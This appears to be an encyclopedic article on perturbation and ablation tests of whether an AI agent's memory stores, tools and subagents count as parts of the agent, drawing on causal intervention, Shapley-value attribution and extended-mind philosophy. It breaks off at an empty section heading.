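# Perturbation and ablation tests of whether a tool or memory is part of an agent

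## What the tests ask and how they are run

In perturbation and ablation tests, a researcher deliberately changes something an agent works with, usually in the middle of a task, and watches what the agent does next. Engineers have long run such tests on computer systems to learn how well they cope with faults. With AI agents, the tests also bear on where an agent ends. An agent built on a language model keeps notes in files, calls search engines and databases, and hands pieces of its work to other agents. The notes file could be considered part of the agent, much as a person's memory is part of the person, or something the agent merely uses, like a carpenter's saw. People disagree about whether taking the file away and seeing if the agent copes can settle the question, because they disagree about what the agent's response shows.

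### The agent and its components

Suppose a user asks an agent for a table of the opening dates and building costs of forty suspension bridges. The agent has a notes file, a web search tool and a subagent, another agent it can call to do part of the job. For each bridge, it searches the web, reads the pages it finds, and writes the date and cost into the notes file. When the only source is a long engineering report, it passes the report to the subagent, which reads it and returns two lines.

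A trained language model, called the base model, produces the agent's text and decisions. At each step it can take into account only the text in its context window, which has a limited size. Ordinary software, called the harness, assembles this text, reads the model's output, calls its tools and manages its memory. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) summarize this structure as "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness", where LLM stands for large language model.

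The work goes round in a loop. Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Lose the Thread*, describe each turn as a thought, an action and an observation. The base model writes some reasoning and then a request, such as a search query. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the context window, and the base model starts again from the longer text. In their notation the context at step t is

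cₜ = (s, q, r₁, a₁, o₁, …, rₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

where s stands for the standing instructions, q for the user's question, and r, a and o for the reasoning, actions and observations so far. The base model has nothing to go on at step t except this text and its own weights. A false date in the notes file therefore has no effect on the base model until the agent reads the file and the date enters the context window. A researcher who corrupts the file and sees no change may only have looked too early.

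The components that may or may not be part of the agent are memory stores, tools and subagents. A memory store, such as the notes file, holds saved information outside the weights and the context window. *Memory tool*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a directory of files that Claude can create, read, edit and delete. The tool's standard instructions direct the model to check the directory before doing anything else, and warn that the context window may be reset at any moment and any unrecorded progress lost. A tool is a program, such as a search engine, calculator or database, that the agent calls to take an action or get an answer. A subagent works in its own context window. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a subagent in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, also has its own instructions and permissions, and returns only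 a summary to the agent that called it.

The bridge agent is hypothetical, but working systems are built the same way. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes a lead agent that coordinates search and citation subagents, with a memory module for combining their results.

Definitions of the harness do not settle which of these components belong to the agent. The textbook by van Duijn and colleagues describes tools as outside the harness, which calls them, while Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code includes tools in the harness.

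### Perturbations and responses

An ablation removes or disables a component. For example, a researcher might delete the bridge agent's notes file halfway through the list. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) experimented on six language models by removing a tool from the set available to the agent partway through a task. The agent's next call to that tool returned a message that it was unavailable.

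A corruption leaves the component in place but makes its content or output wrong. Kraishan, for instance, changed a number by 20 to 60 percent or dropped an item from a list, so that the result kept the type and shape the agent expected. The effect depends heavily on the kind of error. *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) studied an agent whose base model rewrote its text memory every "night", and damaged some of the text before the rewrite. When an answer appeared in several places and at least one copy was intact, the agent answered 75 percent of questions correctly with no corruption, 79 percent when the damaged copies held random text, and 40 percent when they held plausible wrong details. Random text is easy to recognise as damage, but a plausible false detail often overrode the intact copy.

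In a swap, the researcher replaces the original with another component or with content from another task. The bridge agent might open its notes file and find notes on tunnels. Users of Claude Code can make a swap without intending an experiment. If they define a subagent named Explore, it replaces the built-in Explore subagent, which searches through code. Any of these changes can end in restoration, in which the researcher brings back the original and checks whether the agent uses it again. Each of Kraishan's faults occurred only once, so an agent that tried again could use its tool normally.

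The agent's responses fall roughly into four categories. In compensation, the agent carries on with the resources that remain. For example, Anthropic reports that when a user switches off Claude Code's Explore and Plan subagents, Claude reads and explores the files itself. In substitution, the agent finds another component to perform the lost one's function, as when the bridge agent loses its search tool and gets the same pages with a command-line program.

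Repair restores the damaged component itself, and collapse is the loss of the ability to pursue the task. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, produced both with the same fault. The operating system refused the agent access to something it needed for the task, and at first the researchers also blocked the agent from changing the permissions. Across four models, 78.1 percent of those runs ended with no result or with a report that the data was unavailable. "Collapse" describes only the outcome here, since giving up may have been sensible. When the researchers lifted the block, the agent running on DeepSeek-V4 went from 9.7 to 81.9 percent correct on the same tasks, while the agent running on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B went from 0 to 4.2 percent. The component and the fault were the same throughout, so the difference between repair and collapse came from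 the base model and from what its surroundings let it do.

A corrupted component may also draw no response. The agent does not notice, and carries on with the wrong content.

### Why watching is not enough

Observing an agent without disturbing it doesn't show which source it depends on, because in a normal run several possible sources of the same information agree. When the bridge agent fills in its table, every date matches the notes file, but each date may also still be in the context window, in the search result where the agent first found it. The table would be the same whether the agent copied from its notes or never needed them. Even if a log records the agent opening the notes file before every entry, the agent may not have needed the notes.

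To separate the two, a researcher has to intervene to break the agreement, for example by changing a date in the file and leaving the search result as it was. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020), a report from the AI laboratory DeepMind, explains how to reason about interventions on agents using the causal theory of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In that theory, an equation for each variable gives its value in terms of its causes and some random noise. The intervention do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. The probability of an outcome given do(X = x) therefore describes runs in which the researcher set X to x. When something else influences both X and the outcome, this can differ from the probability given X = x, which describes runs in which X happened to take that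 value.

One of DeepMind's examples has real numbers for this. An agent walks up a T-shaped maze to collect a reward pill at the left or the right end. In the mazes an observer sees, the floor is grass or sand, and the type of floor always goes with the side of the pill. Write R for the side of the pill, F for the floor and T for the end the agent chooses. Then

P(T = left | R = left) = Σ P(T = left | F, R = left) · P(F | R = left)

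P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ P(T = left | F, R = left) · P(F)

with both sums running over the two floor types. The formulas differ only in the last factor. In the observed mazes a pill on the left fixes the floor, so the first sum has a single term. When the researcher places the pill, the floor is as likely to be grass as sand, and an agent that follows the floor will go wrong about half the time. That happened with an agent that had trained only on the matched mazes: it chose correctly with probability 0.996 under observation and 0.536 under intervention. A second agent, trained on all four combinations of floor and pill, scored 0.996 both times. Nothing in their ordinary behaviour would have told an observer which was which.

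### The floor-memory experiment

Déletang and colleagues then applied the method to memory, asking whether an agent stores a piece of information internally or in its surroundings. The experiment is an early demonstration on very small agents in a gridworld, a simulated floor of square tiles where the agent moves one tile at a time. It is still a clear example of this kind of test.

The maze is again a T, but with a wide corridor. At the start, the agent passes a cue, which is a grass tile if the reward is at the left end and a sand tile if it is at the right. The agent sees only one tile around its body, so it can no longer see the cue when it reaches the junction. Two agents learned the task. Agent a's network had a recurrent layer, which can hold information from one step to the next. Agent b's network had no such layer, so it could not store information internally.

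Without interference, both agents nearly always found the reward. They took much the same path, moving to the side of the corridor where the reward lay and staying there. This made the researchers suspect that the agents might not need to remember the cue. An agent that moves to the left wall on seeing grass can then follow that wall without remembering the grass.

The experimenters let the agent see the cue and walk freely for three steps. Then, in a randomly chosen half of the runs, they pushed it to the opposite wall and did not intervene again. After the push, an agent with the cue in internal memory should cross back, while an agent that relied on the wall should carry on to the wrong end. They estimated the probabilities from 1,000 rollouts (simulated runs) for each case.

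| Situation | Agent a (internal memory) | Agent b (none) |
|---|---|---|
| Cue for left, no push: reaches left end | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| Cue for right, no push: reaches right end | 0.996 | 0.977 |
| Cue for left, pushed to right wall: reaches left end | 0.996 | 0.107 |
| Cue for right, pushed to left wall: reaches right end | 0.996 | 0.004 |

The estimation method leaves a little probability for outcomes that never occurred, so 0.996 may well mean that agent a never failed. After the push, agent b almost always went to the wrong end, because its position still carried information that was now false. An agent that had lost the information would have guessed and found the reward half the time. The push was therefore a corruption rather than an ablation, as those terms are used above.

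Agent b's design guaranteed that it had no internal memory, so the experiment checked the method against a known answer. The researchers also had to guess where the information might be, so an agent that marked the cue by something other than its position could have passed the push test without internal memory. They also used a simulator that can rewind a run exactly and branch it at any step. Language-model agents vary more from run to run, but researchers can fork a run from a saved checkpoint, as *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) did with social-deduction games. They can also replay a run with one recorded tool response altered, as Mazumder and Lia (2026) do in *AgentCheck*.

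### Dependence and constitution

The push established causal dependence, because agent b's choice changed when its position changed. Constitution is a stronger relation. A component at least partly constitutes a process if it is one of the things that make up the process, and not only a cause acting on it. A lamp goes equally dark whether its filament breaks or the power station fails, although only the filament is part of the lamp.

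Agent b is hard to classify. Its position beside the wall preserved the cue as the agent moved from one end of the corridor to the other. One could call that position agent b's memory, and so count more than the network as part of the agent, or one could equally say that agent b had no memory and followed a wall. Both descriptions fit the figures of 0.107 and 0.004. Déletang and colleagues call this "external memory", which was enough for their purpose of finding out whether an agent's behaviour was fragile.

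Engineers of language-model agents can often leave open the question of what really belongs to the agent. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) borrow from the philosophy of extended cognition, whose stock example is Otto, an imagined man who relies on a notebook in place of his failing memory. They conclude from it that the line between agent and environment is a design choice that affects performance, but they do not adopt its stronger claims about what is really part of the agent.

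A test of parthood has to support those stronger claims, and the main views differ on how to infer constitution from dependence. One view holds that the right kind of dependence is enough. Others require ready access and trust, influence that runs in both directions, or a role in keeping the agent itself going. Some philosophers hold that no experiment of this sort could settle the question.

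## The case for causal dependence

On the simplest view, a component is part of an agent to the degree that the agent's behaviour depends on it. Suppose the bridge agent gets 90 percent of its entries right with the notes file and 50 percent without it. The difference of 40 percentage points then measures how far the file is part of the agent. The argument for this view is an analogy with the brain. Damage to a region used for remembering makes a person worse at remembering, and nobody doubts that the region is part of the person. If losing a notebook has the same effect, it seems arbitrary to treat the notebook differently because it lies outside the skull.

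One attraction of the view is that an ablation can measure dependence. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that the model, prompt, tasks, token budget and scoring must stay the same for this to work. Dependence also comes in degrees, which suits a notes file that the agent needs when a task covers forty bridges but hardly needs when it covers three. Measuring dependence requires no theory of mind or cognition, because people who disagree about whether an agent thinks can still agree on how much worse it does without its notes.

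### Memory in the environment

Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) give the most exact version of the argument in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*. They study reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, and measure how much the environment can reduce the internal memory an agent needs. They conclude that the environment can serve as an agent's memory. Proponents of the dependence view go further and count that memory as part of the agent.

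An artifact, in their sense, is an observation that guarantees an earlier, different observation. If o is an artifact of o′, then for some earlier time t′

P(Oₜ′ = o′ | Oₜ = o) = 1

In their example, Alice folds the corner of a page when she stops reading and unfolds it when she starts again. When she sees a folded corner, she can be certain she saw the page unfolded earlier, and she doesn't have to remember the page number.

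Their main result, the Artifact Reduction Theorem, concerns an agent's history H, which is the sequence of its observations and actions. If H has m observations and includes an artifact, there is a shorter history H′ with m − 1 observations such that

I(Oₜ₊₁; H) = I(Oₜ₊₁; H′)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The shorter history is therefore just as good for predicting the next observation. To prove this, Martin and colleagues delete the earlier observation, made k steps ago, and split the information in the full history into two parts:

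I(Oₜ₊₁; H) = I(Oₜ₊₁; H′) + I(Oₜ₊₁; Oₜ₋ₖ | H′)

The last term is what the deleted observation adds to H′. This term is zero because H′ still contains the artifact, which determines what the deleted observation was. The proof requires the artifact to determine when the earlier observation occurred, not only that it occurred, so the theorem covers fewer cases than the everyday examples suggest.

Measuring the saving requires a comparison in which the artifacts no longer work. An artifactless copy of an environment has the same observations, actions and rewards, but enough added noise that no observation guarantees that another occurred earlier. In Alice's case, pages would sometimes fold themselves. An agent's capacity is its number of learnable weights. If an agent with capacity C achieves performance P in the original environment, it externalizes memory if every agent of the same design with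 capacity C or less does worse than P in the copy. If an agent with a larger capacity C′ matches P in the copy, then C′ − C is an upper bound on the externalized memory, because some capacity between the two might also have been enough.

The same comparison could work for the bridge agent, with its context window size as the measure of capacity. A researcher would remove the notes file and measure how much larger the window had to be for the agent to do equally well.

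### Experiments with visible paths

Martin and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of 13 × 13 cells, each with its own faint pattern of black and white pixels. The agent saw the 3 × 3 block of cells around it and had to find an unmarked goal. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and sent the agent back to the start. Some environments had a visible path on the floor, unlike the control environment.

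The researchers used two kinds of agent. A linear Q-learning agent estimates the value of each move as a weighted sum of the pixels it sees, and had 16, 64, 256, 400 or 576 weights per move. A deep Q-network, or DQN, makes the estimate with a neural network, which here had two or three layers and 4 to 32 units per layer. They ran every combination with thirty random seeds, so that each agent started from thirty different sets of weights. The linear agents collected these average total rewards:

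| Visible on the floor | 16 weights | 64 | 256 | 400 | 576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Path 8 steps too long | 553 | 2,655 | 8,896 | 8,874 | 9,258 |
| Misleading path | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 | 9,143 | 9,553 |
| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| Landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
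| Agent's own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

With the shortest path visible, an agent with 16 weights collected more than three times as much reward as an agent with 64 weights and no path. Martin and colleagues conclude that the agent externalized at most 64 − 16 = 48 weights per move. That looks too low for an upper bound, because the smallest agent to match the 16-weight agent's reward without a path had 256 weights. This puts the bound at 256 − 16 = 240 weights per move.

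The linear agents with fewer weights also had a smaller field of view. An agent with 16 weights saw only a patch of 4 × 4 pixels. The DQN agents all saw the whole block, and they benefited from the shortest path too. A two-layer network with 32 units per layer collected 4,442 with the path, more than the 4,179 that a three-layer network of the same width collected without it.

The linear agents externalized memory to some extent with all the fixed markings. They did so even with landmarks, geometric shapes that marked no route, so they were not simply following paths. The DQN agents did so with every fixed marking except the misleading path, which headed towards the goal and then veered off. No DQN agent with that path significantly outperformed one with a larger network and no path.

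The evidence is weakest in the last experiment, the only one in which the agents made their own marks. Their movements left a trail that gradually faded. The only significant result was that the agent with 256 weights and a trail did better than the agent with 400 weights and no trail. Even this result is fragile, because without a trail the agent with 400 weights happened to do worse than the one with 256. Compared with the 256-weight agent without a trail, the trail's advantage was 757, or about 1.4 standard errors. The researchers left DQN out of this experiment because it could not learn a good policy while the trail kept changing.

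In a talk also called *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin (2026) gives a short argument for counting all of this as memory. Achieving a goal takes a fixed amount of capacity, which can come only from the agent or the environment, so if an agent achieves the same goal with less capacity of its own, the environment must have supplied the rest. The premise that the amount is fixed is doubtful, because a path painted on the floor may make the goal easier to reach, as a signpost does, so that less memory is needed in total. The rewards in the table would be the same whether the path supplied memory or reduced the need for it.

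### Electricity and gravity

Cutting the power stops the bridge agent completely, while deleting its notes only makes it perform worse. If dependence were all that mattered, electricity would be more a part of the agent than the notes file. Gravity would also count as a part, since a robot that learned to walk on Earth probably couldn't walk without it. Hardly anyone counts these background conditions as parts of an agent, so the dependence view seems to include too much.

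*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) describes an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording disabled every transistor of a simulated microprocessor, one at a time, and checked which video games would still start. Some transistors were necessary for particular games. But a transistor performs a simple operation and is not specific to any one game, and Jonas and Kording called the results "grossly misleading". We can know that a game depends on a transistor and still know little about what the transistor does for it.

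A defender of the view can count only dependence on content. Changing a date in the notes file changes that date in the table, whereas no change in voltage would turn 1931 into 1937. This restriction excludes the power supply, but it still counts every web page the agent reads as part of the agent. Martin and colleagues' definition also excludes electricity, because only an observation that carries information about the past can be an artifact. Both exclusions require a condition about information in addition to dependence. Other philosophers answer the power supply objection by requiring influence in both directions, since an agent does not normally act on its power supply.

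### Components that hide each other

A test of causal dependence can also count too little as part of the agent. Suppose an agent has two memories, A and B, that hold the same information. It succeeds with probability 0.9 when it has either or both, and 0.3 when it has neither. Removing A alone lowers the probability of success by 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, and so does removing B alone. Judged by single ablations, neither memory is part of the agent to any degree, although removing both lowers the probability by 0.6.

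The Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it, deals with this. Start with no components and add them one at a time, noting how much each one improves performance when it arrives. Then average over every possible order. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, define it for n components as

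φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(Sᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Sᵢ)]

The sum runs over all n! orders, Sᵢ is the set of components that come before i in a given order, and v(S) is the performance with only the components in S intact. Because v is defined as 0 when nothing is intact, the 0.3 that the agent achieves with neither memory has to be subtracted first, which leaves 0.6 to divide between the two memories.

| Order | A adds | B adds |
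|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.6 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Each memory gets 0.3, and the two shares add up to the 0.6 that the memories jointly contribute.

Working agents show partial masking of this kind. In *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 400 graduate-level theorems to translate into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The agent had up to three tools: error messages from Lean's compiler, a search tool for definitions, and a specialised translation model. With no tools, 19.75 percent of the translations were faithful. Adding only search raised this by 13.25 points. Removing search from the agent with all three tools lowered the score by only 1.75 points, from 60.5 to 58.75 percent, because the compiler's messages covered most of what search had provided. Calculated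 over all eight combinations of tools, the Shapley value of search is about 7.0 points, compared with 32.5 for the compiler and 1.2 for the translation model.

Lesion studies face the same problem. In these studies, scientists infer what a part of the brain does from what goes wrong when it is damaged. A second lesion can undo the harm of the first, which neuroscientists call the Sprague effect. *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) introduced a method that applies the Shapley value to combinations of lesions. Fakhar and Hilgetag later used it on a small neural network that played the arcade game Space Invaders. Removing one neuron with all its connections had little effect, yet removing only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than removing any other connection. The neuron stood for "no action",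 and the connection suppressed its activity. Across combinations of lesions, the neuron ranked as the most important in the network.

How much a researcher misses by removing one thing at a time depends on the task. Deutscher, Meilijson and colleagues (2008), in *Can single knockouts accurately single out gene functions?*, used a computer model of yeast metabolism with 619 genes. Single deletions missed at least a third of the genes that contributed to growth, but the genes they found accounted for about 95 percent of the total contribution. For some narrower tasks, such as making one particular nutrient, single deletions found only a fifth of the contributing genes. Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024), in *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, used brain damage data from 581 stroke patients to simulate functions that depended on regions they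 had chosen. Methods that analyzed the damaged regions jointly identified the chosen regions more accurately than methods that analyzed each one separately.

### Degrees that depend on the comparison

The Shapley value therefore answers the masking objection, but it requires testing all 2ⁿ combinations of n components or estimating from a sample of them. It still doesn't give a component one fixed degree of belonging. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five components in language-model agents. With a small Llama model, an instruction to reflect after each step had a value of 0.004 on a question-answering test and 0.065 on a mathematics test. Adding it to an agent that already had tools lowered the question-answering score by 0.072 with the small model and raised it by 0.072 with a much larger one. Planning had a negative value on both tests. On the dependence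 view, planning would belong to the agent less than a component with no effect does, but a harmful component can still be part of an agent, as an inflamed appendix is part of a patient.

Averaging doesn't solve the problem of electricity either. If we add the power supply to the example of the two memories, with success at 0 whenever the power is off, the power supply gets a Shapley value of 0.7 and each memory gets only 0.1.

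The values also depend on how many substitutes exist. With the power supply left out again, if the user copies memory A to four more places where the agent can read it, there are six interchangeable memories and each one's share falls from 0.3 to 0.1. But the agent may go on using A exactly as before and never open the copies, and then it is hard to see why A should have become less a part of the agent.

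## The case for ready access, trust and smooth use

On other views, whether a component is part of an agent depends on how the agent treats it, not on how many substitutes it has. On these views, a component is part of an agent if the agent routinely turns to it, reaches it easily and trusts what it finds there, or if the agent uses it so smoothly that the agent stops noticing it.

### Otto's notebook

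*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins with the computer game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit a gap. A player can press a button to turn a shape or imagine it turning. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio measured about 300 milliseconds in all for the button and about 1,000 for the imagined turn, and found that players often press the button just to see whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the computer does. They think the implant's work would surely count as part of the player's thinking, and they see no good reason to treat the button differently because it is outside the head. Their general rule, now known as the parity principle, is that a process in the world is part of thinking if it would count as part of thinking had it happened in the head.

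Clark and Chalmers extend the argument from processes to beliefs with the story of Inga and Otto. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. She believed the museum was there even before she recalled the address. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto, too, believed the museum was there before he looked it up.

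Saying that Otto has a belief about the address explains his actions more simply than saying he believes only that the address is in his notebook. The second account adds a step about the notebook to every explanation of what he does, and nobody explains Inga's actions by her beliefs about her own memory. Clark and Chalmers also describe Twin Otto, who is identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake, and so walks there. They conclude that the two men have different beliefs, and that the difference lies in their notebooks.

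A defender of causal dependence could agree with all of this. Clark and Chalmers remark that removing the external component lowers a person's competence, as removing part of the brain would. But someone who looks up the museum once in a guidebook depends on the guidebook for that walk as much as Otto depends on his notebook, and Clark and Chalmers would hesitate to say that this person already had the belief. They therefore list four features of Otto's case that make it convincing. The table below applies each one to an agent's memory store.

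| Condition | Otto and his notebook | What it predicts for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Constant use | He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant | The agent reads the store unprompted whenever it bears on the task |
| Direct availability | He can find an entry without difficulty | Reading is quick and usually succeeds |
| Automatic endorsement | He accepts an entry as soon as he reads it | The agent acts on an entry without checking it |
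| Past endorsement | He accepted the information when he wrote it down | Entries that the agent accepted and saved count, but planted ones may not |

Clark and Chalmers are confident about every condition except past endorsement, since a person might acquire a belief through subliminal perception or memory tampering. They ask whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had slipped into his notebook, and leave the question open.

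### What the conditions predict

The conditions deal with several cases that are problems for the dependence view. The power supply is always available, but it holds no content for the agent to retrieve and accept. A web page that the bridge agent reads only once fails the condition of constant use, as the guidebook does. If the agent never opens the copies of a memory, they fail this condition too, while the original passes.

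The size of the drop in performance matters much less. Without his notebook, Otto might ask a passer-by the way, but Inga might do the same if she forgot the address, so recovering this way doesn't show that the lost memory was external. A short interruption doesn't show this either. Inga keeps her beliefs while she sleeps, and by the same reasoning Otto keeps his while he showers without his notebook.

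Corrupting the notes file is more informative here than ablating it. Suppose a researcher changes a date in the bridge agent's file. If the file is an integrated memory, the agent should open it without a reminder and copy the false date into its table. Acceptance alone is weak evidence, though, because the agent may accept everything it reads. A better test would put the same false date in the notes file for some runs and on a web page for others. If the agent checks the date only when it comes from the web page, it treats the file as something closer to its own memory. Occasional checking does not count against the file, because an agent may doubt an opening date of 1037 for a suspension bridge just as a person doubts a memory that seems wrong.

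Unprompted use is also hard to identify in an agent. If standing instructions tell the model to check the store first, as they do with Anthropic's memory tool, frequent reads in the log are weak evidence of what the base model would do without them. This hardly matters if the harness is part of the agent, because the agent as a whole still consults the store constantly.

### Access as a time limit

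In *Memory in the Loop*, Khan and Lipizzi (2026) turn the conditions of constant use and direct availability into a limit on how long reading a memory store can take. They argue that a store can serve as an agent's working memory only if reading it takes little time compared with a step of reasoning. Otherwise the agent has to ration its lookups, and the store is more like a service that it consults.

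Suppose each step of reasoning takes time r, each lookup takes time c, and the designer lets memory use at most a share β of the total. An agent that makes f lookups per step spends fc on memory out of r + fc. Setting fc/(r + fc) equal to β and solving for f gives the largest number of lookups per step that the agent can afford:

f_max = β/(1 − β) · r/c

If an agent reasons for one second per step and spends 10 percent of the step's total time on lookups, it has about 0.111 seconds for them. A store that runs inside the agent's own program answers in 116.6 microseconds, which allows about 953 lookups per step. When the agent reaches the store and a query-encoding service over a network, a lookup takes about 312 milliseconds, and the agent has time for only 0.36 lookups per step.

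This limit is stricter than what Clark and Chalmers intended. They imagine that Inga's friend Lucy has a biological memory with a slow connection to the rest of her brain, and say she still believes whatever she can retrieve without a struggle. Khan and Lipizzi avoid a conflict by applying their limit only to working memory. Otto needs seconds to find a page, so by their formula his notebook is a long-term memory. Khan and Lipizzi also concede that no measurement of speed will persuade philosophers who deny that close coupling can ever make a resource part of cognition.

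Their main experiment varied only the speed of the store. A language model worked through 24 security alerts, six in each of four turns. Half the alerts were reworded duplicates of earlier ones, and the model could see only its last four exchanges, so it lost track of much of its earlier work. For each alert it decided whether to investigate. Before an investigation went ahead, a piece of code called a loop guard searched the store for an earlier investigation of the same incident and blocked any repeat. The guard had 100 milliseconds per turn for its lookups. Once the time left was too short for another lookup, investigations went ahead unchecked. The researchers ran five sets of alerts for each delay and model:

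| Added delay per lookup | Lookups within the limit, per run | Repeats out of 12, GPT-5-nano | Repeats out of 12, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 ms | 19 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 15 ms | 17 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 30 ms | 8–9 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| 50 ms | 4 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 110 ms | 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

The models recognised about five of the twelve duplicates without help, so the number of repeats levels off near seven. The difference between no delay and a 110-millisecond delay has the lowest p-value possible with five runs per condition (p = 0.0079).

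Khan and Lipizzi conclude that the speed of a store can change what an agent achieves as well as how long it takes. That is true under their time limit, but their experiment measures causal dependence on the lookups and doesn't show that speed makes a tool part of the agent. A 110-millisecond lookup always exceeds the 100-millisecond limit, so the slowest condition in effect ablated the guard, and the conditions in between removed some of its lookups. When the researchers raised the limit to 500 milliseconds and kept the 110-millisecond delay, GPT-5-nano's repeats fell from 7.2 to 1.6.

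They also tried a common alternative, in which the harness retrieves the store's contents once at the start of each turn and puts them in the context window. This left 0.6 repeats with GPT-5-nano and 0.4 with GPT-5-mini. They could not statistically distinguish these results from the fast guard's zero repeats. A store consulted once per turn thus served the agent almost as well as one consulted before every action, although only the second counts as working memory on their account. Khan develops the fast store that they tested.

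### Stores that agents seldom read

Speed does not make an agent use its memory. In another of Khan and Lipizzi's experiments, a user planned a trip over six turns, stated five requirements early on, and then asked the agent to list them. The agent could see only the last four messages. With no memory store and no instruction to repeat the requirements, four models from the GPT-5 family recalled none in any run. The models recalled all five every time when told to restate every requirement in each reply. When they were instead given tools for saving and recalling facts, their average scores ranged from 3.6 to 4.8 out of five.

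The agents saved between 7 and 17 items per run but read the store only once. That read returned at most eight items, and several of them were often copies of the same requirement. Every requirement that an agent missed was in the store. When the researchers added code that silently skipped duplicate saves, the averages rose to between 4.8 and 5.0, with no change in how the agents read the store.

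Khan and Lipizzi admit that their agents were only loosely coupled to a fast store, even though they had full access to it. They describe this as a failure of automatic endorsement, which they think depends on how a designer builds the loop. The loop guard meets the automatic endorsement condition because its code checks the store before every investigation and acts on the result.

The researchers' own figures suggest a different diagnosis for the trip planner. In all twenty runs with the original memory tools, the agent's final list contained exactly the requirements that its one read had returned. The agent therefore endorsed everything it retrieved but did not use its memory constantly. Even that second point is uncertain, because the researchers had told the agents to call the recall tool when the user asked for earlier information, and the user asked only once.

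Mainen (2026), in *The Library Theorem*, adds that an external store extends an agent's cognition only if it is authoritative, meaning that the agent takes its answer from the store even when it could produce one without it. Mainen arrived at this condition after asking agents to look up entries in numbered pages using a table of contents. Some stores held random strings, some plain integers, and some encyclopedia facts that were probably in the model's training data. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

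With a two-level table of contents, the agent answered every question correctly when the store held 200 integers, but only 27 percent when it held 200 encyclopedia entries. In most of the encyclopedia trials it never opened a page of entries, and in 22 of 30 it used up its whole allowance of text. Mainen's explanation is that the model answered from its training and bypassed the store. Familiar content can't be the whole cause, though, because the same model got every 200-entry encyclopedia trial right with a one-level table of contents. Mainen gives no encyclopedia results for the newer GPT-5.4, which made no errors with random strings.

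The authority condition matters for the bridge agent because its base model has surely learned the opening date of the Golden Gate Bridge. A researcher can test whether the notes file is authoritative by changing that date in the file and seeing which source the agent follows. The model has no learned date for an obscure footbridge, so the same change there would test only whether the agent reads the file.

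Mainen also tested this kind of corruption by shuffling the table of contents so that it pointed to the wrong pages. With 500 random strings, accuracy fell from 94 to 58 percent. An agent with no table of contents scored 94 percent, so having a false one was worse than having none. The agent with the false table followed it to the wrong page, failed to find the entry, and then searched page by page. That fits automatic endorsement fairly well. If Otto's notebook had the wrong address, he would also go to the wrong street first and begin to doubt the notebook only when he saw no museum.

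### Tools that drop out of attention

Otto knows that he is reading a notebook, but a related view, from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, gives more weight to cases where a person is hardly aware of using anything. Someone who hammers well attends to what they are building, not to the hammer. Heidegger calls a tool in this state ready-to-hand. If the hammer is too heavy or the nails are too soft, the tool becomes unready-to-hand, and the person has to attend to it to carry on. A person who stops work and considers the hammer's shape or colour encounters it as present-at-hand, an object with properties.

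Dotov, Nie and Chemero (2010), in *A Demonstration of the Transition from Ready-to-Hand to Unready-to-Hand*, connect this with the idea of an extended mind. On their reading, a ready-to-hand tool is literally part of the cognitive system. When it malfunctions, it stops being part of the system and becomes the problem the system has to deal with.

This differs from Clark and Chalmers' view in what it implies about a short fault. For them, Otto's notebook remains part of his memory while he is in the shower, because he can generally get at it. By contrast, a hammer with a loose head leaves the system as soon as its user has to attend to it, and can rejoin once it is fixed. For the bridge agent, one sign of such a change would be that its written reasoning turns from bridges to the search tool when searches begin to fail. But a language model also writes about other unexpected results, such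 as a surprising date, so a test would need to compare failed searches with interruptions that leave the tool intact.

### The mouse experiments

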